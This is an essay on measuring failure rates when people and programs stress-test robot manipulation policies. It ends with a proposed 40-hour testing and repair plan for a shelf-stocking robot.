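A failure rate depends on the cases as well as the policy. If q(x) is the share of tests that a tester devotes to case x, and f(x) is the chance that the policy fails there, the reported rate is

F = Σ q(x) · f(x)

Suppose that a tenth of all scenes are hard, with a 90% chance of failure, and that the rest have a 30% chance. Random testing gives a failure rate of 36%, and a search that runs 60% of its tests on the hard scenes gives 66%. These invented numbers are close to the results for GR00T-N1.6, which failed in 35.6% or 65.3% of tests, depending on how the program picked them. The model was the same in both cases and only q changed, although Kanwal and colleagues describe the difference as the model's success rate falling from 64.4% to 34.7%.

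A human adversary also changes q, in a way nobody can write down. If a person makes a robot fail in 70% of trials and a program makes it fail in 90%, the program may have found a deeper weakness or just used more extreme cases.

A count of failures can also overstate how many different problems a search has found. A program that finds one bad corner of the table can report 200 failures there, all with the same cause. *VLAMotor* therefore removes scenes that the model represents similarly, and *FATE-VLA* reports how much of the table and how many of the objects its failures cover. Neither method identifies causes, so a single fault could still look like many. For example, a gripper that closes too early would produce failures all over the table with every object.

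A search that reports its worst case also tends to overstate how bad that case is, because the lowest score is partly bad luck. Suppose a policy succeeds in 50% of grasps whatever the shape, and a program tests 100 shapes with 64 grasps each. The worst shape will score around 34% by chance, which looks like a relative drop of about 30%. The drops in the shape search were much larger than this, and the fresh trials with printed objects confirmed that those shapes were harder. Still, anyone who reports the worst case from a search should test it again and report the second result.

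A fair comparison would have people and programs attack the same policy for the same number of hours, under the same limits on what they may do. Judges who don't know the source of each failure would then discard implausible failures and sort the rest by cause. Each side's score would be the number of distinct causes it found per hour. No such experiment appears to have been published.

Neither count is enough to decide whether a robot is ready for use. A hard scene matters in proportion to how often it will occur, and data on that frequency has to come from the place where the robot will work.

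### A plan for forty robot hours

No study has tested the following plan. It is inferred from the evidence on people and programs, and the hours are a judgment rather than a calculation. The plan assumes a team has one policy that puts bottles and mugs on a shelf, a usable simulator, and 40 hours on a real robot. Each trial takes two minutes, including resetting the scene.

| Robot hours | Trials | Work |
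|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | Undisturbed trials |
| 5 | 150 | Five people attack the robot freely |
| 7 | 210 | Physical checks of cases that programs found |
| 8 | 240 | Recording recoveries |
| 3 | 90 | Three new people attack the repaired policy |
| 10 | 300 | Blind comparison of the old and repaired policies |
| 5 | – | Breakdowns and repeats |

The undisturbed trials come first because a policy that already fails most of the time doesn't need an adversary to expose its failures. In *FATE-VLA*, the OpenVLA model failed in 95% of random scenes, and the search raised that rate by only two percentage points. A team with such a policy should improve its ordinary training before trying adversarial testing.

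Next, five people each have an hour to make the robot fail, within limits on force and on the number of touches. They work separately so they don't copy each other. If each person has a 40% chance of noticing a particular weakness in an hour, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the five will notice it. An observer records what each person did and what the robot failed to respond to. The aim is a short list of kinds of failure, such as "carries on after losing the bottle" or "grips tapered mugs too high". The failure rate at this stage means very little.

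The next step is automated search, which uses no robot time. For the tapered mugs, a shape search can find how much taper is needed to cause failures and whether other changes have the same effect. For a bottle that moves, a scene search can vary the distance, direction and timing of the move. If an attacker found that shadows cause the robot to make mistakes, the team can use edited photographs to rank a dozen kinds of lighting, with some caution because the editor may not draw shadows accurately. The team should also run searches on a few features that nobody attacked, because people overlook things, and on household objects a person's choice of handles did no better than a random one.

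A person reviews the worst cases, discards any that would never occur, and completes a sample of the rest by remote control to make sure they are possible. The seven hours of physical checks cover three kinds of failure, with seven cases of each and ten trials per case. Two of the seven cases of each kind should be ones that the policy handles in simulation. If those are just as hard as the others in the physical checks, the simulator does not predict that kind of failure, and the team should go back to disturbing the robot by hand.

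The recovery recordings cover the two worst kinds, 120 for each, with the mistakes cut out or labeled. If the simulator has passed its check, a program can add hundreds of simulated variations, as in *HyperSim*, without using more robot time.

After retraining, three people who haven't seen the robot before attack the new policy. The final comparison then gives each policy 100 disturbed and 50 undisturbed trials on a fixed schedule. Half of the disturbed trials should use disturbances from the first group of attackers and half from the second. The first set favors the repaired policy, which has trained on similar cases, while the second puts it at a disadvantage because those attackers were looking for its remaining weaknesses. The team should therefore report the two halves separately. If the repair helps only with the first half, the robot has learned to handle the kinds of disturbances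 the five original attackers used, but the improvement hasn't carried over to new attackers.

If the team has ten hours instead of forty, it should drop the repair and most of the automated search. Three people could attack for an hour each, and the remaining 210 trials could go to the two worst disturbances they find and an undisturbed control, 70 each.
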